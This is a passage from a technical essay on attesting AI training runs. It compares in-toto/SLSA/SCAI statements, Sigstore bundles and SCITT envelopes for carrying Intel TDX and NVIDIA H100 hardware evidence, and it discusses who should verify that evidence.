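    "tlogEntries": [ … ],
    "timestampVerificationData": { … }
  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payload": "eyJf…",
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    "signatures": [{"sig": "MEUC…"}]
  }
}
```

A relying party can verify the bundle offline if it already has Sigstore's *trusted root*, a file with the certificates and public keys of Sigstore's services.

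1. Confirm that the certificate leads back to Fulcio's root and contains the expected identity and provider.
2. Verify the DSSE signature with the key in the certificate.
3. Recompute the log's root from the inclusion proof, and verify the log's signature on it.
4. Confirm that a trusted timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
5. Hash the checkpoint and compare the result with the statement's subject.

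The identity check is easy to neglect. Anyone with a suitable email account can get a Fulcio certificate, so a valid signature is of very little use until the relying party specifies whose signature it expects. The example command for Sigstore's Go client therefore includes both an expected provider and an expected identity.

The timestamp is essential because nearly everyone will check the bundle after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *package v1*, the code that defines the bundle, requires verifiers to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Every certificate-based Sigstore bundle therefore needs a trusted timestamp, which a SCITT receipt may lack.

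In Rekor version 1 the log signs the timestamp itself, but in version 2, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains, the client fetches one from a separate authority. The first public log for version 2 began accepting entries on October 6, 2025, and Sigstore intended to make it the default once users had upgraded. Version 2 runs in production, but Sigstore now plans to keep version 1 as the public default for the foreseeable future, partly because the move to post-quantum cryptography will require another incompatible change to client software.

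Rekor version 2 doesn't store attestations, and current clients send it a hash even when the envelope is large. A developer who wants people to be able to read a training claim in five years therefore has to distribute the bundle with the model. If every copy of the bundle is lost, the log can still prove that someone signed something, but nobody can recover the statement.

A public log also lets a developer watch for claims that someone else has made under its name. NVIDIA wanted to do this for the release identity of its AICR tool, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why it moved to version 2. Version 1 cannot be searched for a certificate identity of that kind, so NVIDIA would have had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 serves entries in batches of 256, which makes scanning roughly a hundred times faster, so a single worker can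 keep up. (Version 2 can also involve outside witnesses in auditing the log.)

### The training run as SLSA provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for secure software builds. Its provenance predicate describes how a builder turned inputs into an artifact, and a training run fits that description fairly well. The example below omits the https prefix from type identifiers and truncates long values.

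```
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "demo-7.safetensors",
    "digest": {"sha256": "e3f2…"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:fine-tune:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "dataset": "urn:example:corpus-2",
        "baseModel": "urn:example:base-7b",
        "epochs": "3",
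        "learningRate": "0.00002"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"uri": "urn:example:corpus-2", "digest": {"sha256": "a90f…"}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:base-7b",  "digest": {"sha256": "5c1e…"}},
        {"uri": "urn:example:trainer",  "digest": {"sha256": "07bd…"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:example:tdx-h100-trainer:v1"},
      "metadata": {"finishedOn": "2026-03-02T14:05:00Z"},
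      "byproducts": [{
        "name": "run-record",
        "mediaType": "application/vnd.example.run-record+json",
        "content": "eyJi…"
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the checkpoint. `buildType` identifies a template for the process. SLSA recommends that it link to a document explaining every parameter, so a real claim would use a URL. `externalParameters` holds the dataset, base model and training settings that the person who ordered the run chose. `resolvedDependencies` gives the hashes of the files the run fetched, including the container.

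The dataset appears in both the external parameters and `resolvedDependencies` because the two lists differ in how complete they must be. At Build L3, the highest level of SLSA's build track, the external parameters must be complete, meaning that nobody outside the platform had another way to influence the build. Verifiers must check them and should reject any they do not recognise. The list of dependencies is only "best effort", even at L3, so a publisher checking whether a lab trained on its books can conclude little from their absence from `resolvedDependencies`.

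`builder.id` represents everything a relying party has to trust to run the build properly and record it truthfully, including the hardware and the staff. Ordinarily, the relying party trusts a known signer to fill in this field, and SLSA requires the relying party to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, it may accept Google's signature for Google Cloud Build but not GitHub's. If an auditor has published the measurements for `tdx-h100-trainer:v1`, the relying party can also compare them with a TDX quote to check whether the VM was that builder.

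SLSA does not fit the running example perfectly, because it is designed for a build platform that is separate from the customer's job and is trusted to write the provenance. In the running example, one container trains the model and also writes and signs the claim, so a flaw in the training code could corrupt the record. A builder who wanted SLSA's separation could put a small recording program elsewhere in the VM and give it sole access to the run key. Under SLSA, the builder's documentation should also list the fields that the customer's own process generates, which would be nearly all of them in the running example.

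The run record goes under `byproducts`, SLSA's field for files that are not the build's output but may be useful later. A relying party decodes it, hashes it and compares the hash with the second half of REPORTDATA. It must also check that the record and the statement agree on the four hashes. This check is unnecessary with SCITT, where the run record can be the whole payload. The settings are in the statement but not in the run record, so they are linked to the hardware only indirectly, through the run key that signed them and whose hash is in the quote.

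A developer starting from scratch could drop the separate run record and have the VM put the hash of the SLSA statement itself in REPORTDATA. A verifier could then check the quote directly against the payload, but the quote would have to go outside the statement.

SLSA provenance has no field for hardware evidence. The developer could list the quote as another byproduct, but a verifier has no reason to look for it there. SLSA also permits extension fields with a vendor's prefix, such as `examplelab_tdxQuote`. An extension must not change the meaning of any other field, and removing it should not turn a rejection into an acceptance. A quote can meet both conditions. But software that doesn't recognise the extension will treat a claim the same whether or not it includes a quote.

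### Hardware evidence in a SCAI report

SCAI (Supply Chain Attribute Integrity) is a better place for the quote. Melara designed it at Intel because existing formats described builds without carrying enough evidence that the descriptions were true (*Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)*, 2022). A SCAI report lists assertions about an artifact. Each assertion has an *attribute*, such as "stack protected", and can also include the *target* the attribute applies to, the *conditions* under which it holds, and the *evidence* for it.

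Melara's main example resembles the training run. A developer compiles a library inside an SGX enclave, and the compiler's report asserts an "attested platform" with the hardware evidence attached. Someone who wants to use the library verifies the report's signature and then the hardware evidence, for confidence that nobody tampered with the build. In another example, the attribute is ATTESTED HARDWARE, the target is the enclave's program file, and the evidence is a reference to an SGX attestation file, along with that file's hash.

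*Secure boot-attested builder example* does something similar with a TPM, a security chip that records measurements as a computer boots. A relying party needs two in-toto statements. One publishes the expected state of the build machine. The other asserts that the machine that built a program is tamper-evident, and cites a TPM quote as evidence.

For the running example, the report would look like this:

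```
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{"digest": {"sha256": "e3f2…"}}],
  "predicateType": "in-toto.io/attestation/scai/v0.3",
  "predicate": {
    "attributes": [{
      "attribute": "TRAINED_IN_TDX_VM",
      "target": {"name": "trainer", "digest": {"sha256": "07bd…"}},
      "evidence": {
        "name": "tdx-quote",
        "mediaType": "application/vnd.example.tdx-quote",
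        "digest": {"sha256": "81c4…"},
        "content": "BAAC…"
      }
    }, {
      "attribute": "H100_ATTACHED",
      "evidence": {
        "name": "h100-report",
        "mediaType": "application/vnd.example.gpu-report",
        "digest": {"sha256": "2fd9…"},
        "downloadLocation": "…/demo-7/h100-report.bin"
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The report includes the quote itself but only a hash of the GPU's evidence, which is stored in a separate file. SCAI allows both methods. The run key also signs this statement within the same ten minutes. Its subject is the same checkpoint hash, so anyone who has the model can find the training claim and the hardware report together.

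SCAI has no fixed vocabulary of attributes. Melara leaves their wording to producers and consumers, so one lab's TRAINED_IN_TDX_VM might require a known container while another's requires only a genuine Intel processor. A developer can also choose an attribute that claims more than the evidence supports. The H100's report cannot show that the GPU did the training, so the example uses H100_ATTACHED instead of TRAINED_ON_H100. Relying parties should treat the attribute as the developer's summary and judge the evidence for themselves.

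The predicate's identifier has also changed. *Simplify SCAI predicate TypeURI* (Melara, 2024) removed a redundant part of the name and raised the version to 0.3. The TPM example still uses the version 0.2 identifier, and software that looks only for that string will miss newer reports.

### What a typed claim adds

The main argument for in-toto is that strangers can interpret a claim without asking its issuer. Suppose a hospital will deploy a model only if a particular lab signed the claim, the builder is the TDX trainer, and the dataset is corpus-2 with hash a90f. Each condition refers to a standard part of a SLSA statement or its certificate, so the hospital could use the same policy software for models from ten labs and change only the expected values. With a plain run record in a SCITT envelope, the hospital would first have to learn each lab's format.

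Relying parties can also use the dependency list to trace a model back through earlier stages of training. The running example's statement contains the base model's hash, 5c1e, and the base model's developer may have published a statement with that hash as its subject. That statement would list the earlier training data. Because each statement covers one stage of training, this helps resolve whether "dataset" means all the data or only the fine-tuning data. Relying parties can't trace the model past the first developer who didn't publish a statement.

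SLSA's shared meaning has limits. A generic verifier can tell that corpus-2 was an input and the checkpoint was the output, but it can't tell a training set from a test set unless it knows the build type. Two labs could still define their build types differently.

### Existing software and adoption

Much of the software that would handle such claims already exists. GitHub's *actions/attest* generates in-toto claims for the files a workflow produces and signs them with short-lived Sigstore certificates. Sigstore reports that many package registries now support Sigstore-signed attestations. According to the *OCI Storage Encoding Format* documentation for Tekton, a build system for cloud software, most policy engines expect DSSE by default, and Cosign 3, Sigstore's command-line tool, produces bundles by default. JFrog's *Evidence Predicate* takes its definition of a predicate directly from in-toto,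 and customers of JFrog's software registry can run policy checks on the contents.

NVIDIA says the public Rekor v1 log holds billions of entries. Sigstore promises 99.5% availability for that log and has an on-call team to monitor it. Sigstore also lists six clients that work with version 2, in languages including Go, Java, Python and Rust. These figures suggest that Sigstore can handle the volume, but they cover every kind of software signature and so provide hardly any evidence that people use it for training claims.

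Existing tools would also perform only some of the necessary checks. They can verify the signature, identity, timestamp and log entry, match the checkpoint's hash, and compare fields with a policy. They would not normally parse a TDX quote, compare REPORTDATA with the key in the certificate, or look up the right measurements for a training container. A relying party that installs only the standard tools will therefore accept a well-formed claim even if its quote would fail these additional checks.

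### The missing training predicate

A fair objection is that no standard predicate describes attested training. SLSA provenance was designed for compiling software, SCAI covers almost anything, and the example above needed an invented build type and two invented attributes. If every lab invents its own, much of the promised common meaning disappears.

Supporters can answer that both specifications expect this kind of extension. SLSA lets each builder define its own build types, and SignPath, which signs software for other developers, publishes definitions for the claims it issues. Developers can also create new predicate types. Tinfoil, which hosts software in TEEs, has its own for AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX measurements and uses them in Sigstore attestations that follow the in-toto statement format. Its TDX type lists MRTD and the four run-time registers, with RTMR3 left empty. These predicates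 are a working precedent for recording hardware evidence, but they do not describe training. Atlas and AIBoMGen, two systems for recording how models are made, come closer to doing that.

Anyone can propose a predicate to in-toto by opening an issue or a pull request, and in-toto's maintainers vet the ones they publish. The difficult part of creating a training predicate would be agreeing on matters such as how to hash a dataset and which settings to include. Using in-toto would not make that agreement easier to reach, but the group writing the predicate would start with the subject, the signature and the list of inputs already settled.

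SLSA is developing a *Build Environment track* with three levels of assurance about the machine that performed a build. The top level requires hardware-backed evidence and, in practice, a confidential VM such as TDX or SEV-SNP. Software in the VM must sign a claim that ties the hardware quote to the identifier of one particular build, and SLSA suggests SCAI for this claim. The platform must check the measurements before it starts the build and must publish the result, for example in SLSA's format for verification summaries.

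If labs adopted this, a relying party would know where to find the quote and the verdict on it. But the track assumes that the software in the VM is trustworthy, whereas in training provenance that software belongs to the party making the claim. Its section on distributed builds is still a placeholder, and large training runs use many machines. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November 2025 without the track, and SLSA describes the draft's requirements as subject to significant change.

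So the objection is right about the current standards. A developer who publishes a claim in 2026 has to write some of the vocabulary, but much less than with SCITT.

### Certificates for people and workflows

Another objection is that Fulcio does not accept an enclave or a measurement as an identity. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists the identities it does accept: email addresses, GitHub and GitLab workflows, Kubernetes service accounts on the main clouds, and a few kinds of name for other users and workloads. Fulcio also does not require an attestation quote. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid token from a trusted provider is sufficient "proof of ownership" of an identity.

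This matters if a relying party looks only at the certificate. Suppose an employee uses the lab's account to get a certificate for a key on a laptop, then signs a claim that a TDX machine trained the model. The certificate would contain the same identity as the real VM's, and every standard Sigstore check would succeed.

In the running example, the relying party can detect this because the laptop's key would not match the key hash in any quote from the training VM. Fulcio therefore doesn't need to support TEEs. A certificate for a measurement alone would be less useful to a regulator, who wants to know which company to contact. The relying party must run the key comparison itself, though, and standard Sigstore clients do not include it.

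Some developers who would prefer a certificate that already implies a hardware check could get one through SPIFFE, a standard for naming workloads that Fulcio supports. Chainguard's *A deep dive on Sigtore's Fulcio* shows a certificate whose identity is a single run of an automated task. A lab could operate an identity server that verifies a VM's quote before giving the VM a SPIFFE token, which Fulcio would exchange for a certificate. Relying parties would have to trust the lab's server to have checked the quote properly, unless they also received the quote and checked it themselves.

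The public Fulcio would accept such tokens only if its operators added the lab's server to their configuration. Sigstore's documentation currently lists only one SPIFFE provider. Fulcio is open source, so the lab could run its own instance instead. Relying parties would then have to install that instance's root certificate before they could verify anything, and Sigstore would lose much of its convenience.

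## The case for putting in-toto statements inside SCITT envelopes

A developer can use SCITT and in-toto together because in-toto gives a claim its structure without requiring a particular envelope or log, while SCITT specifies the envelope and the rules for logs but accepts any payload. The training claim could be an in-toto statement, signed in COSE with the run key, that the developer registers with a transparency service. Birkholz and colleagues anticipate this and name both in-toto and SLSA among the payload formats suitable for software.

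Sigstore fits this scheme less well because it has its own certificates and log, and its bundles hold DSSE envelopes. A developer who adds SCITT to a Sigstore bundle therefore duplicates some functions.

### Who argues for layers, and who objects

Xygeni's *Attestation format* explains that the in-toto framework treats the envelope as a separate layer from the statement and the predicate. Melara let the producer and consumer of a SCAI report choose its signature format. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes DSSE as a wrapper and Sigstore as a way to sign and log, both separate from the statement. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) treats SCITT as a base layer that leaves the meaning of claims to profiles and to the systems that rely on them.

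Developers of the two systems discussed the overlap in January 2023, when Joshua Lock and Zachary Newman presented Sigstore to the SCITT working group. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2023-scitt-03* (2023), Newman said Sigstore's log was pluggable and could take other formats and signatures. Cédric Fournet, a co-author of the SCITT architecture, replied that the two projects might have different goals for transparency, that SCITT applies its policies before registration, and that the solution had layers. Another participant found SCITT more rigorous on policy and Sigstore lighter and easier to use, and wanted the two to interoperate. IETF minutes from that July record Fournet saying that Sigstore's focus was "very different" because it made signatures transparent.

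Richard Barnes had been more sceptical when Birkholz first asked for time to present SCITT at an IETF meeting. In his reply, *Request for session at IETF 113*, Barnes (2022) listed Sigstore among several earlier attempts at the same thing and wrote that it was not clear how SCITT differed from or improved on them. Fournet's point about policy is a fair answer only if a transparency service has a policy worth applying. A service that admits every authenticated submission adds little to what Rekor offers beyond a signed issuer and subject.

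In January 2024, in-toto's maintainers discussed why anyone should put a software component list inside an in-toto statement when it could go straight into DSSE. According to their notes, the statement's subject provides a standard link to the artifacts, but people without in-toto software have to unwrap the statement before they can use the list. Putting a training claim in an in-toto statement inside a SCITT envelope has the same drawback, but the link is more useful there because SCITT has no standard place for a checkpoint's hash.

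### A bare statement as the payload

The simplest arrangement drops DSSE. The run key signs the in-toto statement directly in COSE (long values are again cut short):

```
18([
  <<{                                 / protected header /
    1: -7,
    3: "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
    15: {
      1: "urn:example:lab",           / issuer /
      2: "urn:example:lab:demo-7"     / SCITT subject /
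    },
    33: [h'3082…', h'3082…']          / certificate chain /
  }>>,
  {},
  '{"_type": "…/Statement/v1",
    "subject": [{"digest": {"sha256": "e3f2…"}}],
    … }',                             / payload: the statement /
  h'2d7a…'                            / signature by the run key /
])
```

Field 3 serves the same purpose as the signed payload type in DSSE. After appraising the TDX quote, a relying party makes four more checks.

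1. Verify the receipt and the COSE signature.
2. Hash the public key in the certificate and compare the result with the first half of REPORTDATA.
3. Hash the checkpoint, look for the result among the in-toto subjects, and apply a policy to the predicate.
4. Take the run record out of the predicate's byproducts, compare its hash with the second half of REPORTDATA, and confirm that it agrees with the statement.

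An in-toto statement keeps all its content inside a SCITT envelope, and in-toto policy software can read it once other software has verified the COSE signature. A transparency service can read it too. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service to validate payloads of particular content types, so an operator could refuse any training claim whose `builder.id` it does not recognise.

The developer does lose the Sigstore bundle and its Rekor entry, as well as the trusted timestamp unless the transparency service puts one in its receipt. The developer also can't use tools that expect DSSE. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, for example, describes a DSSE envelope as the outer layer of each evidence file.

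### A complete DSSE envelope as the payload

The developer can keep DSSE by making the whole DSSE envelope the payload of the COSE message. The DSSE signature then covers the in-toto statement, and the COSE signature covers the envelope, including the DSSE signature.

If the run key makes both signatures, the outer one adds no evidence about the machine and only satisfies SCITT's signature requirement. The two signatures provide more information if the run key signs the DSSE envelope inside the VM and the lab's release key signs the COSE message later. The inner signature then links the statement to the training environment, and the outer one identifies the organisation that published it.

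With two keys, a relying party has to compare the right one with the quote. REPORTDATA contains the hash of the run key, so software that hashes the key in the COSE certificate instead would reject a true claim. The relying party should do the following.

1. Verify the receipt and the COSE signature, and decide whether to trust the outer issuer.
2. Rebuild the string that DSSE signs, and verify the inner signature with the run key.
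3. Compare the run key with the quote, then check the statement and run record as before.

Step 2 is difficult in practice because a DSSE envelope can include a key identifier but not the key itself, and the quote has only the key's hash. Sigstore solves this by storing the certificate in the bundle, outside the envelope. A developer who nests only the DSSE envelope loses that certificate, the timestamp and the Rekor proof. Using the entire bundle as the payload keeps all three.

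The transparency service must verify the outer signature but may ignore the inner one, so it could issue a valid receipt for an envelope whose DSSE signature is invalid. SCITT also does not define what the outer signer asserts about the inner signature. The lab might have checked it thoroughly or merely forwarded the file. The nested form is also larger, because DSSE encodes its payload in Base64. A 1,874-byte statement becomes 2,500 characters before the rest of the envelope is added.

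### The hash of a Sigstore bundle as the payload

A lab that already publishes Sigstore bundles can leave them untouched and register their hashes. The COSE hash envelope suits this purpose. Its payload is the SHA-256 hash of the bundle file, and the protected header describes that file:

```
258: -16,                             / payload is a SHA-256 hash /
259: "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
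260: "…/demo-7/demo-7.sigstore.json"  / where to find the bundle /
```

At the SCITT working group's March 2025 meeting, Jon Geater presented much the same sequence for artifacts in general: making a payload from an artifact, hashing it with the hash envelope, submitting it, and attaching the receipt (IETF, 2025). The hash envelope format was still a draft then. The November 2025 revision of *COSE Hash Envelope* (Steele, Lasker and Birkholz, 2025) listed four implementations, of which one was a prototype, two were previews and one was an alpha release. The IETF published the final standard in July 2026.

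The relying party first checks the receipt and the COSE signature, then hashes its copy of the bundle and compares the result with the payload. It then verifies the bundle with ordinary Sigstore software and makes the usual comparisons with the quote. Someone who doesn't need SCITT can skip the COSE file and still verify the bundle.

Timing usually rules out signing the hash envelope with the run key. A bundle contains Rekor's inclusion proof, so nobody can hash the finished file until Rekor returns the proof. The program would have to keep the key until then, and the VM would have to keep its network connection. A release key is the more natural choice, and it can sign years later.

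The transparency service can't apply a policy to the training claim unless it obtains the bundle separately. Neither log has to hold a readable statement, so someone has to keep the bundle. The bundle must also stay byte-for-byte identical. If a model registry reformats its JSON or upgrades it to a newer bundle version, the Sigstore signature can still verify, but the hash in the SCITT log will no longer match.

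In-toto's maintainers considered something comparable in February 2024, a predicate that would refer to evidence stored elsewhere. In their notes, they called it sensible in some cases but pointed out that users would have to fetch the evidence. The SCITT group has not settled the question of "statements about statements". When it came up at the March 2025 meeting, Birkholz wanted to finish other work first.

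### Why a signature does not survive a change of envelope

A developer with a DSSE signature might hope to copy it into a COSE message, since the payload is the same. This fails because a signature covers more than the payload. For the same in-toto statement, DSSE and COSE sign these two inputs:

```
DSSE:  DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1874 {"_type":…
COSE:  ["Signature1", <protected header>, h'', <payload>]
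```

COSE encodes its four items in CBOR. The empty third item is for data that an application supplies separately. The signing inputs differ from the first byte, which is 0x44 (the letter D) in DSSE and 0x84 (the CBOR code for a list of four) in COSE. The signing algorithm hashes its input, so the two hashes are unrelated, and a signature on one input won't verify against the other. Changing the envelope therefore requires signing again with the private key.

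In the running example, the program erases the private key when the run ends. A developer who later wants a Sigstore bundle can't get a certificate for that key from Fulcio, which issues one only to someone who can sign with the key. The developer has three ways around this.

One option is to sign both versions during the run, which takes a fraction of a second and needs no second quote. But a COSE signature covers the issuer, the subject and any certificate in the protected header, so the developer must settle these before training finishes. Birkholz and colleagues also require issuers to avoid using a key for more than one purpose, and it is debatable whether signing one claim in two formats breaks that rule. A cautious developer could create a key for each format and put a joint hash of the two public keys in the first half of REPORTDATA.

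Another option is to tie the hardware evidence to the statement itself, as *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) does for software builds. The system writes an in-toto statement with SLSA provenance inside a confidential VM. It puts the statement's SHA-256 hash in the first 32 bytes of the report data and the build requester's nonce in the rest. The chip's signature on the report also commits to the statement, so the VM needs no signing key of its own. Anyone can later wrap the statement in COSE or DSSE without breaking that link.

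The drawback is that a stranger can also wrap the in-toto statement in a SCITT envelope, so the envelope may identify a publisher who had no part in the run. Arko and Asad convert the JSON to a canonical form before hashing, so a verifier can recover the right bytes even if someone has changed the spacing. A training program could combine the two methods by putting the run key's hash beside the statement's hash and writing the nonce into the statement.

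If the developer did neither, a third party has to vouch for the conversion. SCITT allows independent auditors and reviewers to be issuers. An auditor could verify the Sigstore bundle and the quote, then register a new signed statement in its own name. The new statement should include the original bundle or its hash, so that relying parties can repeat the checks. If the auditor copies only the in-toto statement, relying parties have to trust the auditor that the run key signed it.

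Even then, the second half of REPORTDATA would match the run record, so a relying party could use the hardware evidence to confirm that the hashes of the dataset, base model, container and checkpoint came from the VM. The run record does not include the number of epochs or the learning rate, so the relying party would have to trust the auditor for those.

### Fields that do not match

Nesting also leaves two sets of metadata in one file, and they correspond only roughly.

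| In-toto with Sigstore | SCITT | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `subject`: a list of artifacts, each with hashes | Subject: one string | The string can be a name, and may disagree with the hashes |
| Certificate: an identity and the provider that vouched for it | Issuer: a URI, if the header identifies a certificate | An email address is not a URI, and the provider has no field |
| `predicateType`: the kind of claim | Field 3: the payload's media type | All in-toto statements share one media type |

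The subject in the SCITT header can be a stable name, such as `urn:example:lab:demo-7`, while the subjects in the in-toto statement are identified by exact hashes. But a service that does not inspect payloads would register a statement named demo-7 even if the hash inside belonged to demo-6. Relying parties should therefore use the name to find claims and the hash to decide whether a claim applies to their file.

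SCITT participants ran into the naming problem in September 2024 while discussing an interface for exchanging component lists. Their *Community Meeting Topics* mention the lack of consistent identifiers and add that a media type "is not enough".

A GitHub workflow's identity in a Fulcio certificate is already a web address and can serve as the SCITT issuer. An email address such as `release@lab.example` could become `mailto:release@lab.example`, but the SCITT architecture has no rule for this, so two developers might do it differently. A Sigstore policy also distinguishes an address that Google vouched for from the same address vouched for by another company. The SCITT issuer alone would not show this difference, so a relying party should also check the certificate.

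An in-toto statement cannot establish on its own who signed it. In early 2024, in-toto's maintainers discussed adding a signer field, but they were unsure what would go in it and expected backward compatibility problems. SLSA's `builder.id` is no substitute because it identifies the build platform.

The difference in types affects registration policies most. A service that reads only headers could not distinguish a training claim from a SCAI report or a vulnerability scan, because all three would be labelled `application/vnd.in-toto+json`. If the payload is a DSSE envelope or a hashed bundle, the header describes that outer file, and the predicate type is even harder to read. An operator could parse the payload or require developers to repeat the predicate type in an extra protected field. Repeating it is easier for the service, but somebody must then check that the two copies agree.

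### A checkpoint split into many files

If the fine-tuned model consists of 30 files, a single in-toto statement can list all 30 hashes, but the SCITT header has room for only one subject.

- Use the model's name as the SCITT subject and list the 30 files in the statement. This needs one signature and one log entry. Someone who finds a stray file can't look up its hash in the log unless the service indexes payloads.
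- Register 30 statements, each with one file's hash as its SCITT subject. Every file is then easy to look up, but no single statement says how many files make up the model, so a missing file could go unnoticed.
- Write a manifest of the 30 hashes, and use the manifest's hash as both the SCITT subject and the only in-toto subject. The two fields now agree, and software can compare them directly. The manifest has to accompany the model.

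Listing the files in the statement also creates a risk. If a relying party's software accepts the checkpoint as soon as one file matches, an attacker can replace any of the other 29. In February 2024 in-toto's maintainers discussed whether a statement with several subjects is about all of them together or each separately, and thought the specification might need a slight clarification. For a model, the software must match every file it loads and confirm that none is missing.

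The manifest is the safest option for a model that people load as a whole, although the name-based subject is better for collecting corrections. A developer can use both by making the name the SCITT subject and the manifest's hash the in-toto subject. Arko and Asad combine the inputs of a build in a Merkle tree, which lets a builder prove that one dependency belongs to the set without revealing the others. The same method would work for checkpoint files. With 30 files, each proof needs at most five hashes, or 160 bytes.

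### Who would write the mapping

Two labs that nest in-toto statements in SCITT envelopes will produce compatible files only if they make the same choices about subjects, issuers and types. A profile could specify those choices, but the SCITT working group is poorly placed to write one. According to the IETF (2024) minutes, Birkholz suggested a guidance document in July 2024 to connect the group's specifications with others, and A.J. Stein supported the idea. Mike Prorock warned against standardising too much, and Deb Cooley pointed out that the group's charter included no such document.

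The charter came up again in November 2025 in a discussion of claims about hardware supply chains. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, SCITT statements can easily include such claims, but the group could not publish anything about them at that time. In-toto's maintainers do publish new predicates, and a training predicate could specify how its subjects should appear in a SCITT header. Labs would still have to persuade the operators of transparency services to apply the same rules.

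## Who checks the hardware evidence, and when

A transparency service can check the TDX quote and the GPU report before it logs a training claim, or it can log the claim and leave the checking to whoever relies on the model. According to Cédric Fournet, SCITT differs from Sigstore in that it applies its policies before registration. This difference matters for training claims only if a log should check hardware evidence.

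### What each log has to check

A SCITT service must check the issuer's signature and the mandatory headers, and its operator decides what else, if anything, it checks. Birkholz and colleagues require the service to apply the most recently registered version of its policy.

It is less clear how much of a statement a service may check under its registration policy. Birkholz and colleagues define the policy in terms of the envelope's metadata and call the payload opaque, yet they let a service validate particular types of payload. In a June 2023 working group discussion, one participant preferred "agnostic" to "opaque" because recipients need to understand what they are consuming, according to the IETF (2023) minutes. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by putting the hardware evidence in the protected header, which a service may inspect under any interpretation.

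Sigstore's *Rekor* (2026) describes a server that validates entries and a log that stores them, which other parties can query later to make their own trust decisions. Sigstore explains that version 2 clients send a hash instead of the DSSE envelope, so Rekor never receives any hardware quote the envelope contains. It receives a signature, a certificate and a hash, and can check only whether they are consistent with each other. A lab that wanted Rekor to check hardware evidence would have to modify it, as the builders of Atlas did.

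### A policy for the training run

In the running example, suppose the developer puts the quote and the GPU report in the protected header and uses the run record as the payload. To test the evidence, a transparency service could register the following policy and admit only statements that pass every rule.

| Rule | Data needed from outside the statement |
|---|---|
| The quote's signature chains to Intel's root certificate, and Intel has revoked nothing in the chain | Intel's root certificate and revocation lists |
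| Intel rates the processor's patch level as up to date | Intel's signed list of patch levels, in a version that the policy specifies |
| Debug mode is off | None |
| MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 match one entry on an approved list, and that entry's container is the one in the run record | The approved list |
| The first 32 bytes of REPORTDATA are the SHA-256 hash of the public key in the signing certificate | None |
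| The last 32 bytes of REPORTDATA are the SHA-256 hash of the payload | None |
| The H100's report chains to NVIDIA's root certificate, NVIDIA has revoked nothing in the chain, and the report's nonce is the same key hash | NVIDIA's root certificate and revocation status |
| The H100's firmware and driver match NVIDIA's reference values | NVIDIA's signed reference values |

The approved list has to treat the five register values as a set. If the service checked each register separately, a developer could combine the kernel from one approved image with the container from another, a pairing nobody had examined. The policy also has to specify which encoding of the public key to hash, because the same key can be written as different bytes.

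The software to run such a policy largely exists. The SCITT community's test server lets an outside program decide whether to admit an entry by returning "insert", "denied" or "failed" (SCITT Community's *Registration Policies* has a demonstration). An operator could use "failed" for an outage at a chip maker, so that the developer knows to try again. Intel has a policy language that covers several TEEs in one verdict. Microsoft's SCITT service runs on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which already checks hardware evidence from its own servers. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that an operator can require a new server to present an endorsement of its measurement from an accepted issuer, and that the hash of the server's security policy should match a field in AMD's report.

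Testing evidence about other people's machines would be a new use for these tools. Microsoft says its service's registration policies control formats, permitted issuers and compliance with organisational or regulatory rules. Evidence from large training runs could also exceed a service's size limits. A Microsoft test deployment accepted requests of up to 1 MB, and each H100 report contains 64 hashes, so the reports from several hundred GPUs would not fit in one statement.

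### The case for checking at admission

The benefit is that one organisation checks the hardware evidence, which thousands of relying parties would otherwise have to check themselves or, more likely, would skip. A hospital that downloads a model probably has nobody who can parse a TDX quote. If the hospital trusts a log with the policy above, it can check a receipt instead.

Early checking also catches mistakes while the developer can still correct them. If the developer left debug mode on, or the program sent the H100 the wrong nonce, the service would refuse the claim on the day of the run, and the developer could repeat a short fine-tuning job. If a relying party found the same mistake two years later, the program would already have erased the run key, and the developer could not produce better evidence for that run.

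Training needs an early check of its hardware evidence more than most uses of TEEs do, as a comparison with confidential inference shows. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two arrangements for customers who send encrypted requests to its models. For Intel machines, Intel's verification service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, which the customer's software checks. For AMD machines, the customer's software appraises the CPU evidence and uses NVIDIA's service to check the GPU. Customers can safely make these checks themselves because the machine is still running, and they get fresh evidence by sending it a new nonce each time they fetch its encryption key. Once a training run is over, nobody can challenge the VM again, and relying parties have only the evidence that the developer saved.

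### The case against using the log operator

Most of the policy is mechanical, but maintaining the approved list requires judgement. Before adding a training container, someone has to read its code, rebuild it, and decide whether an administrator could interfere with the run. They must do this again for every new version of the container, and add new measurements whenever the firmware or kernel changes. An organisation that runs a reliable log may have no particular skill at reviewing training code.

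Relying parties will also want different rules. Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy* notes that in most attestation scenarios the relying party administers the policy, even though Microsoft's service runs it. Relying parties may disagree, for example, about how out of date a machine's patches can be. Fortanix, a confidential computing company, explains that Intel publishes several signed lists of acceptable patch levels that are valid at the same time. The valid versions used to be at most six weeks apart. After the security update of March 12, 2024, Intel kept an outdated list valid for up to six months, and after the update of November 12, 2024, it allowed twelve months. A defence ministry might reject a machine that had gone unpatched for eleven months while a hobbyist might accept it, but a transparency service has to choose one threshold for both.

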